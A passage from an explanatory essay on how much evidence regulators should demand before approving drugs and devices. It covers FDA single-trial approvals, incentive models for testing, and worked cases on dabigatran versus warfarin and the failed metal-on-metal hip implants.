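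Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the fall. American courts bar many injury claims against the makers of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. A company whose device moves to a lower class can lose that protection, which gives it a reason to make the device safer.

The FDA tends to relax the rules for a type of device once doctors understand it well, so Rogers's findings on these devices may not apply to an unfamiliar implant. This would also explain why he and the stent researchers reached different conclusions. Testing was valuable for new stents because doctors still had a lot to learn about them, and less valuable for devices whose main dangers they already knew.

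### How strict thresholds discourage useless drugs

Approval standards also affect which drugs companies decide to test. Aleksey Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) starts from the fact that a company usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless. If the trial costs *c*, approval is worth *b*, and a useless drug passes by luck with probability *α*, the company can expect to profit from running the trial when

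*αb* > *c*.

A regulator can therefore discourage such trials by setting *α* below *c*/*b*. A good drug is likely to pass whatever the threshold, so a strict threshold mostly deters trials of bad ones. The table applies this comparison to three standards of proof. In the top row, the company pays for a second trial only if the first succeeds.

| Standard of proof | Chance that a useless drug passes | Testing it pays if approval is worth more than |
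|---|---|---|
| Two trials, each with a 2.5% threshold | 0.06% | 1,640 times the cost of a trial |
| One trial with a 2.5% threshold | 2.5% | 40 times |
| One trial with a 27.9% threshold | 27.9% | 3.6 times |

If a trial costs $50 million and approval requires two successes, a company would gamble on a useless drug only if approval were worth more than $82 billion, and no drug is likely to be worth that much. If approval requires only one success, the figure falls to $2 billion, and a successful drug for a common disease can be worth more than that. The last row uses the threshold that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer. At that threshold, it would be worth testing many drugs that companies thought unlikely to work.

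Few companies know that their drug is useless, and one that did would also have to worry about its reputation and about insurers refusing to pay. The argument is stronger for drugs that a company merely doubts. But requiring large or repeated trials can also stop a company from testing a good drug for a small market. Tetenov's formula suggests that regulators should be strictest with drugs that would earn the most, and could require less evidence when a disease is rare and the likely profit is small.

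### One trial instead of two

American regulators had been moving toward fewer trials long before two FDA leaders made a single pivotal trial the normal requirement in February 2026. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* covered 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. Later approvals were based on fewer pivotal trials, and those trials had less rigorous designs but lasted longer.

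*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 2024. From 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of studies per approval | 3.41 | 1.39 |
| Approvals supported by three or more | 59.1% | 5.6% |

In 2024, the FDA approved 69.4% of new drugs on the basis of a single trial. Congress had encouraged flexibility with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, but Narayan and colleagues say their study can't show whether the law caused the move toward fewer trials. The pandemic also disrupted trials in the middle of the period. The study counted trials rather than patients, so it treats one large trial as weaker evidence than two small ones. Even so, the new policy seems mostly to have made official what the FDA was already doing.

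The agency has also tried to speed up its own reviews. Under a programme announced in June 2025, a company whose product serves the "national interest" can get a voucher for a decision in one to two months. In *Political interference threatens drug safety standards*, Blum and Rubin (2026) object that the FDA hasn't defined how it chooses recipients and that political appointees decide. They add that the agency already had programmes, authorised by Congress, that could deliver a decision within six months. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about rushed decisions, the short deadline is also a risk.

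### Treatments for very few patients

For some diseases, even one ordinary trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his particular mutation. That November, Prasad and Makary, the two officials behind the single-trial policy, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments like this. A company would have to identify the biological defect that causes the disease, aim the treatment at that defect, and know how patients fare without treatment. It would also have to confirm that the treatment had reached its target and show that patients improved. After approval, it would keep collecting data on safety and how long the benefit lasts.

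The requirement that patients improve is the most important of these. The drugs in the CAST trial also had a plausible mechanism and hit their target, yet they killed patients. But improvement in a few patients is convincing only if the disease rarely gets better by itself, so the pathway suits a steadily fatal disease with a single genetic cause much better than one whose symptoms come and go.

On 14 October 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a broader Rare Disease Framework Initiative. The agency wants to match its requirements to each disease, its patients' needs, the type of product, and the evidence that researchers can realistically collect from a small population. It published a white paper and called a public meeting for 28 October. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the framework could make approval less of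 a "guessing game" for investors. Knowing in advance how much evidence the agency will accept would also help patients, but the announcement describes aims without setting a standard of proof.

### Follow-up studies that arrive late

All these policies rely on researchers to learn after approval what they didn't learn before it. The FDA has had broad power to require follow-up safety studies since 2007. Steven Woloshin and colleagues found that about half of the studies it ordered in 2009 and 2010 were complete after five or six years, and a fifth hadn't started. According to The Rheumatologist, the FDA replied that 88% of all its required studies were on their original schedules in 2015. Both figures could be right, because a study counts as on schedule if its deadline is years away. The number of studies that have produced results is more useful to a patient taking the drug.

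Accelerated approval, the FDA's route for drugs with only preliminary evidence, has a similar record. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from ICER, a group that assesses the value of drugs, cites an analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2021. Half had become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Some of the rest were too recent to judge, and others had failed or stalled.

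The same paper cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra life-years by 2022. The average gain, about three and a half months per patient, includes both large successes and drugs that did nothing. The gain is still substantial, and patients would have missed much of it if regulators had always insisted on complete evidence.

Since 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The reform is sensible because a trial is harder to finish once patients can get the drug without joining.

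### The $10 trillion estimate

In June 2026 Tomas Philipson, who had led the 2008 study of user fees, published a much larger estimate of the cost of delay. He writes in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026) that cutting one year from the FDA's "decade-long approval process" would be worth about $10 trillion. In *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases*, the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, the free-market group that published the report, estimates that saving one to six years would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026) puts the range at $4 trillion to $61 trillion.

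The 2008 study valued a saving of roughly a year in review times at $14 billion to $31 billion, so the new figure is 300 to 700 times as large. Some of the increase is reasonable, because the market has grown and the new estimate includes medical devices and the extra innovation that faster approval would encourage. But the estimate depends heavily on the value Philipson puts on each product. He assumes consumers gain about 15 times what they pay, and compares this to someone who pays $5 for a toothbrush but would have paid $100 to be able to brush their teeth for a year. If nearly all of the $10 trillion goes to consumers, assuming a gain of 3 times what they pay would reduce the total to about $2 trillion.

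A multiple of 15 may be fair for medicine as a whole, which includes antibiotics and HIV drugs, but it is too high for the typical new drug because most patients already have a treatment. In publicly funded trials, new treatments reduced the death rate by only about 5% on average compared with established ones. A patient who gets the typical new drug a year sooner therefore gains much less than the full value of being treated.

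The FDA's review also accounts for little of the decade in question, usually less than a year. Philipson told Macias (2026), in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*, that trials of effectiveness take up most of the time. Saving several years would therefore mean running those trials faster or skipping some of them.

Some of his proposals, such as better trial designs and using AI to help review applications, could save time without losing evidence, but dropping trials would lose the information they provide. FDA figures show that only 25 to 30% of drugs that enter phase 3 get through it. Without those trials, patients would get many of the failures as well as the successes, and pay for them. An estimate of the value of getting approved products sooner counts only the successes. A full account would subtract what patients spent on the failures, along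 with the harm done when they took a useless drug instead of one that works. $10 trillion is therefore not a reliable measure of how much people would gain from weaker standards of proof, though delay is certainly expensive.

### What data would settle it

The single-trial policy could provide an unusually clear test of the old two-trial rule. Some companies will already have a second trial under way when the FDA approves their drug on the first. If the agency made them finish and publish it, researchers could count how often the two trials agreed. Frequent agreement would mean that the old rule had mostly delayed good drugs, while frequent failures would show how many false approvals it had prevented.

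False rejections are harder to count, but the FDA began publishing many of its rejection letters in 2025. Researchers could track how patients fared in other countries that approved the rejected drugs. That count would still leave out drugs that companies abandoned before applying.

The FDA could use a lottery to separate the effect of a fast review from the effect of the kind of drug that gets one. It could define who qualifies for a one-to-two-month voucher and, if qualified applicants outnumbered vouchers, choose among them at random. But serious problems are uncommon, so researchers would need about 140 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Carpenter reported, 15% against 5%. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so this would take more than five years even if every one of them entered the lottery.

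There are many more patients than drugs, so studying patients would give researchers more data. They could use linked medical records to compare deaths and hospital admissions among everyone with a disease, in places where a new drug arrived early and places where it arrived late. That would measure lives saved and lives lost in the same people and the same units, which none of the studies of the user-fee law did.

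## Two choices worked through: blood thinners and hip implants

Doctors and patients rarely have data that good when they have to choose. In 2010, people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, could take warfarin or a new drug called dabigatran. A few years earlier, many people who needed a new hip could have a conventional one or a newer design in which metal rubbed against metal. Dabigatran turned out well for most patients, and the metal hips turned out badly. The evidence available at the time already supported dabigatran much more strongly than it supported the metal hips.

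### Warfarin or dabigatran in 2010

In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the heart and form a clot, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Warfarin reduces this risk by making blood less likely to clot. Doctors had prescribed it since the 1950s and knew its dangers well. It causes bleeding, most seriously inside the skull, where bleeds are twice as common as with aspirin. It also interacts with food and other drugs, so patients need frequent blood tests to keep the dose right. Many people who needed warfarin never took it or stopped taking it.

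Dabigatran blocks a single clotting protein, thrombin, and patients take a fixed dose without regular tests. *Dabigatran versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Connolly, Ezekowitz and colleagues, 2009) reported the results of the RE-LY trial, which randomly assigned 18,113 patients in 44 countries to warfarin or one of two doses of dabigatran and followed them for a median of two years. The table shows the trial's rates for the higher dose, 150 mg twice a day, converted to events per 1,000 patients a year.

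| Event | Warfarin | Dabigatran 150 mg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stroke | 15.7 | 10.1 | −5.6 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 7.4 | 3.0 | −4.4 |
| Any major bleeding | 33.6 | 31.1 | −2.5 |
| Major bleeding in the gut | 10.2 | 15.1 | +4.9 |
| Heart attack | 5.3 | 7.4 | +2.1 |
| Death from any cause | 41.3 | 36.4 | −4.9 |

A bleed in the brain counts as both a stroke and a major bleed, so the rows overlap and their differences can't be added together. The reductions in stroke and in bleeding inside the skull were too large to attribute to chance. The reduction in deaths was less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 23% reduction to no reduction.

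Dabigatran's maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, paid for the trial, but a Canadian research institute managed the data. Patients on warfarin knew what they were taking because doctors had to adjust their dose, which could have affected which problems they reported. But the experts who judged each stroke or bleed didn't know which drug the patient had taken. Dabigatran did worse than warfarin on heart attacks and gut bleeding, which makes a general bias in its favour less likely.

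### The missing antidote and other unknowns

Doctors in 2010 had good reason to hesitate over dabigatran. An earlier thrombin blocker, ximelagatran, had seemed about as good as warfarin until researchers found that it damaged the liver. Connolly and colleagues therefore tested patients' livers every month for the first year. Enzyme levels that suggest liver damage appeared in 1.9% of patients on the higher dose of dabigatran and 2.2% of those on warfarin. These results made it much less likely that dabigatran shared ximelagatran's problem, though they couldn't rule out very rare liver failure.

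Dabigatran also had no antidote, whereas doctors can counteract warfarin with vitamin K or clotting factors if a patient bleeds badly. But the RE-LY results already included the effects of having no antidote, because patients who bled on dabigatran during the trial didn't have one either. Even so, fewer patients died on dabigatran than on warfarin. According to *A new era of stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a later review, 13 patients on the higher dose had fatal bleeds inside the skull, compared with 32 on warfarin. Counting the missing antidote as an extra harm would therefore count it twice, unless ordinary hospitals treated bleeding much less well than the hospitals in the trial.

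### How large a hidden harm would cancel the benefit?

The trial found 4.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients a year on the higher dose. If we adjust for the modest record of other new treatments, using the same starting assumptions as in the earlier drug trial example, the estimate falls to about 4. An undiscovered harm would have to kill about 4 in every 1,000 patients a year to cancel that benefit.

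A harm that large could hardly have occurred during the trial, because the comparison of deaths from any cause already includes deaths within two years from side effects that nobody recognised. To cancel the benefit, a harm would have to appear later or affect people unlike those in the trial.

A delayed harm has to be larger, because patients benefit before it begins. If a drug prevents *b* deaths a year, patients take it for *T* years, and the harm begins after *t* years, the break-even rate is

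*bT* / (*T* − *t*).

For a patient who takes dabigatran for ten years, a harm that began in the third year would have to kill 5 in 1,000 each year (4 × 10/8). This ignores deaths from other causes.

Most undiscovered harms are much smaller than that. The risk tax estimated earlier from the record of drug withdrawals was 0.4 deaths per 1,000 patients, a tenth of dabigatran's benefit even if the tax applied every year. Patients in RE-LY took the higher dose for a total of about 12,000 patient-years. By the rule of three, a distinctive fatal side effect with no cases in that time could still kill about 1 patient in 4,000 a year, or 0.25 per 1,000.

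Readers who distrust the figure for deaths can use the figure for disabling or fatal strokes instead. Dabigatran prevented 3.4 of these strokes per 1,000 patients a year, a result much less likely to be due to chance than the figure for deaths.

### What the four positions would have advised on dabigatran

RE-LY met the burden of proof that supporters of the precautionary principle put on a drug's maker, because it was large and counted strokes and deaths instead of a surrogate such as a blood test. But someone who followed Public Citizen's seven-year rule would have stayed on warfarin until 2017, unless they counted dabigatran as a breakthrough. If the difference in the trial persisted, 1,000 patients who waited would have had about 39 extra strokes (5.6 a year for seven years).

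Waiting was more reasonable for people who did well on warfarin. Patients in RE-LY had the right level of warfarin in their blood 64% of the time on average. *Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation* reports that dabigatran's advantage in preventing deaths was greater at hospitals where patients spent the least time at the right level.

If both kinds of error count equally, dabigatran was clearly the better choice for patients like those in the trial. Weighting harm caused by treatment more heavily would hardly have changed this, because warfarin is also a treatment and caused more of the worst bleeds.

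A patient could try dabigatran and stop at any time, and the drug would mostly leave the body within a few days. But the patient would learn only about common side effects, such as indigestion, which affected about 11% of people on dabigatran, twice the rate on warfarin. A patient who went a year without a stroke would learn very little about either drug. If the confidence interval for deaths covered all the possibilities, a doctor following Manski's minimax-regret rule would have given dabigatran to everyone like the trial's patients, because it was no worse than warfarin even at the pessimistic end of that interval.

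Given the decision, patients could have weighed gut bleeding against bleeding in the brain, and indigestion against blood tests. Some might have preferred the lower dose, 110 mg, which prevented about as many strokes as warfarin and caused 6.5 fewer major bleeds per 1,000 patients a year. American patients couldn't choose it, because the FDA approved the higher dose in October 2010 but not the lower one.

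### What happened after 2010

When researchers checked RE-LY's records again and updated the count of events, the difference in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. In 2015, FDA researchers published a comparison of about 134,000 older Americans who had started dabigatran or warfarin. As in the trial, those on dabigatran had fewer strokes, fewer bleeds inside the skull and more bleeding in the gut. They also had fewer deaths, and their rate of heart attacks was no higher. Patients had not received the drugs at random, but the close match with RE-LY makes the result more believable. In October 2015, the FDA approved an antidote, idarucizumab, which reverses dabigatran's effect within minutes.

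Dabigatran did turn out to be dangerous for people with mechanical heart valves. RE-LY had excluded people with severe heart valve disorders, but some people with mechanical valves also need a blood thinner for life. Eikelboom, Connolly and colleagues (2013), in *Dabigatran versus warfarin in patients with mechanical heart valves*, describe RE-ALIGN, a trial of the drug in people with these valves. They stopped the trial after enrolling 252 of a planned 405 people. Nine patients on dabigatran (5%) had a stroke, compared with none on warfarin, and major bleeding affected 4% of patients on dabigatran and 2% on warfarin. The FDA warned doctors not to give dabigatran to people with mechanical valves.

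A 5% stroke rate is 50 strokes per 1,000 patients, about nine times the number dabigatran prevented per 1,000 patients each year in RE-LY. The break-even calculation didn't cover this risk because it applied only to people like those in RE-LY. Patient Care Online lists possible explanations, including lower drug levels than expected in the first month and differences in how clots form on mechanical valves. RE-ALIGN was a good way to find the danger because it exposed fewer than 200 people to it before the researchers had an answer.

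### Metal-on-metal hips in the mid-2000s

An artificial hip has a ball that turns inside a cup in the pelvis. Usually the ball is metal and the cup is lined with polyethylene, a plastic. The plastic slowly wears away, especially in younger and more active patients, who may then need a revision, an operation to replace all or part of the implant. By the mid-2000s many surgeons were using a large metal ball in a metal cup instead. According to Newcastle University, they believed this design resisted wear and was less likely to dislocate.

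One such implant was the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), which DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, introduced in 2003. DePuy sold one version that capped the patient's thigh bone and another, the ASR XL, that replaced the whole joint. According to the National Joint Registry's *NJR 20th Annual Report 2023* (2023), one common type of metal-on-metal hip, fixed without cement, rose from 1.9% of all British hip replacements in the registry in 2004 to 11.1% in 2008. In the United States, 35% of hip replacements in 2009 were metal-on-metal.

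### Clearing a device because it resembles an older one

In 1976 Congress intended the riskiest medical devices to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. But it temporarily let companies sell some of them by an easier route, called 510(k). A company using this route has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have got there the same way. At the end of 2012 the easier route was still open to 19 types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hips.

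The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces the implant's ancestry through 95 earlier devices, including 52 cup components, over more than five decades. Companies can use an older device as a comparison even if nobody ever assessed its safety and effectiveness, or if its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

Small differences can also accumulate along such a chain. If each new device failed 3% more often than the one before, nobody would notice the change from one device to the next, but the tenth generation would fail about a third more often than the original (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). European regulators had not required better evidence either. Cohen (2012), in *Where's the data, DePuy?*, writes that large metal-on-metal total hips reached the world market without any clinical studies of their safety and effectiveness.

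### How much could a better hip add?

Conventional hip implants already lasted well. A Newcastle University lecture cites a 2002 review in which 83% of Charnley hips, a classic metal-on-plastic design, survived for 20 years. Even a hip that never failed would have spared only about 17 patients in 100 a revision over that time. Only about 3 in 100 hips needed revision within the first five years, so a new design could improve very little on early results.

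Suppose a surgeon in 2005 thought that a new design would either halve the number of revisions or cause 10 extra revisions per 100 patients within five years. If *g* is the number of revisions avoided in the good case and *h* is the number added in the bad case, the new hip is the better choice only when the probability of the bad case is less than

*g* / (*g* + *h*).

The table applies this to a younger patient who needs the hip for 20 years and an older one who needs it for five. The last column counts each revision in the bad case as twice as harmful as an ordinary one.

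| Patient | Revisions avoided per 100 if the design works | Revisions added per 100 if it fails | Highest acceptable chance of failure | If those revisions are twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 8.5 | 10 | 46% | 30% |
| Older | 1.5 | 10 | 13% | 7% |

The older patient should have refused unless the surgeon was almost sure of the design. For the younger patient, the choice was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. But the calculation overstates the case for the new hip, because the extra revisions come early, most of the avoided ones would come many years later, and a bad design may keep failing after year five.

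Counting a revision in the bad case as twice as harmful was reasonable too. Replacing an implant is usually harder than putting in the first one, and metal debris made it worse. The BMJ reported that debris from failing ASR hips destroyed soft tissue around the joint and left some patients with long-term disability. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* cites early findings that half of the patients who had a revision because of metal debris had major complications, and more than a third needed yet another operation.

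### What the joint registries found

Joint registries revealed the problem. They record the patient and the implant in nearly every joint replacement in a country, and link any later revision to the original operation. The Australian registry began in 1999 and now receives reports from over 300 hospitals (Lewis, Gill and colleagues, 2025, *Lay Summary*). Analysts can use these records to compare how quickly different implants fail, even though some patients had surgery last year and others two decades ago.

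| Hip | Revised within five years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ASR XL, England and Wales | about 13% | about 3% for all hips |
| ASR cap, Australia | 10.9% | 4% for other hips of this type |
| Large metal-on-metal hip in younger women, England and Wales | 6.1% | 1.6% for metal-on-plastic |

The figures in the first row come from *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, and those in the second from *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. The third row comes from *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012), a study of 402,051 hip replacements.

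Smith and colleagues also found that the large ball, which surgeons had expected to help, made metal-on-metal hips fail sooner. Among 60-year-old men, 3.2% of these hips with a 28 mm ball needed revision within five years, compared with 5.1% of those with a 52 mm ball. In all-ceramic hips, a larger ball lowered the rate from 3.3% to 2.0%. A change that improves one implant can therefore make a similar one worse, which is a serious weakness in clearing devices because they resemble existing ones.

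Registry patients don't get their implants at random, and surgeons may revise a hip more readily once they hear it is faulty. Smith and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, and neither problem easily explains gaps this wide.

According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry first reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the ASR XL. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand, and recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

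Ashley Blom, one of Smith's co-authors, pointed out that most metal-on-metal hips did not fail, but saw no reason to take the risk when patients had other choices (Hawkes, 2012, *Study confirms metal-on-metal hips are more likely to fail than other devices*).

### What the four positions would have advised on hips

Supporters of the precautionary principle would have asked DePuy for a clinical trial first. This would have been practical, since a trial with only about 110 patients in each group, followed for five years, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a revision rate of 13% against 3%. Researchers ran trials of other metal-on-metal hips, but these were too small. *Overview of Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Total Hip Arthroplasty (34,020 Patients)* found 30 trials with 2,912 patients in total, an average of fewer than 50 per group. Nearly all the trials that measured metal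 in patients' bodies found more of it with metal-on-metal hips, but patients did about equally well with either kind of hip.

The seven-year waiting rule would also have worked, because the ASR was introduced in July 2003 and recalled seven years and one month later.

A surgeon who weighed both kinds of error equally would have ruled out the metal hip for most older patients. For younger patients, the surgeon's advice would have depended on a guess about how likely the untested design was to fail badly. A surgeon who guessed 20% would have recommended it, and the patient could have been badly hurt.

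Patients can't easily try a hip implant and then switch, so the new design had little option value for its first users. Learning from a small first group could still have helped later patients. Before any trial, the share of metal hips that would last five years could have been anything from 0 to 100%, compared with 97% for conventional hips. Under Manski's rule, (100 − 97)/100, or 3%, of patients would have received the new design, but surgeons used it in a much larger share.

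Informed patients might have disagreed about the metal hip. A 45-year-old runner who expected to wear out a plastic lining had more reason to risk it than a 75-year-old. But *Living with a recalled implant* notes that patients often don't know an implant's track record. To choose for themselves, they would have needed to know at least that the company had sold the design without testing it in a clinical study.

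### What separated the two choices

| | Dabigatran | Metal-on-metal hip |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with the old option | About 16 strokes and 7 bleeds inside the skull per 1,000 patients a year | About 3 revisions per 100 patients in five years |
| Tested gain | About 6 fewer strokes and 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 a year | None |
| Reversing the choice | Stop taking the drug | Another major operation |
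| Time for serious harm to show | Mostly within the two-year trial | Four or five years |

The size of the benefit shown in trials mattered most. Warfarin's dangers left plenty of room for improvement, but without the RE-LY trial they would have been a poor reason to choose dabigatran. Warfarin was also dangerous for patients with mechanical heart valves, yet dabigatran was worse for them.

Harm that takes years to appear is more serious when people can't reverse the choice. A surgeon who began implanting a bad hip in 2004 might not have learned of the problem until 2009, after five years of giving it to patients. Those patients couldn't stop using it. The University of Bristol quotes an estimate that more than 500,000 Americans and 40,000 people in the UK were left with metal-on-metal hips and a higher risk of failure. Patients can switch from a bad drug as soon as they learn of the problem,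 although this won't undo a stroke they have already had.

These features help decide how much evidence to demand, but they don't predict whether a new treatment will succeed. Surgeons began using another new material, cross-linked polyethylene, at around the same time. It competed with the same durable hips, was just as hard to remove and also took years to judge, but it worked. Medical Device Network reports that among more than 240,000 Australian patients, 6.2% of hips with the new plastic needed revision within 16 years, compared with 11.7% of those with the old. *Survivorship of modern total hip replacement to 30 years* (2026) estimates that 93.6% of hips with modern plastic or ceramic surfaces last 20 years. Requiring a 20-year record before any new implant went on sale would have delayed this improvement for a generation of patients.

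According to *World Report*, Dutch surgeons routinely use implants that an expert panel has rated highly for their track record, and they test new ones in studies that use X-rays to detect early signs of trouble. The national registry then monitors the results. Implants with a proven record have substantially lower revision rates, though this may be partly because surgeons choose unproven ones for unusual cases.
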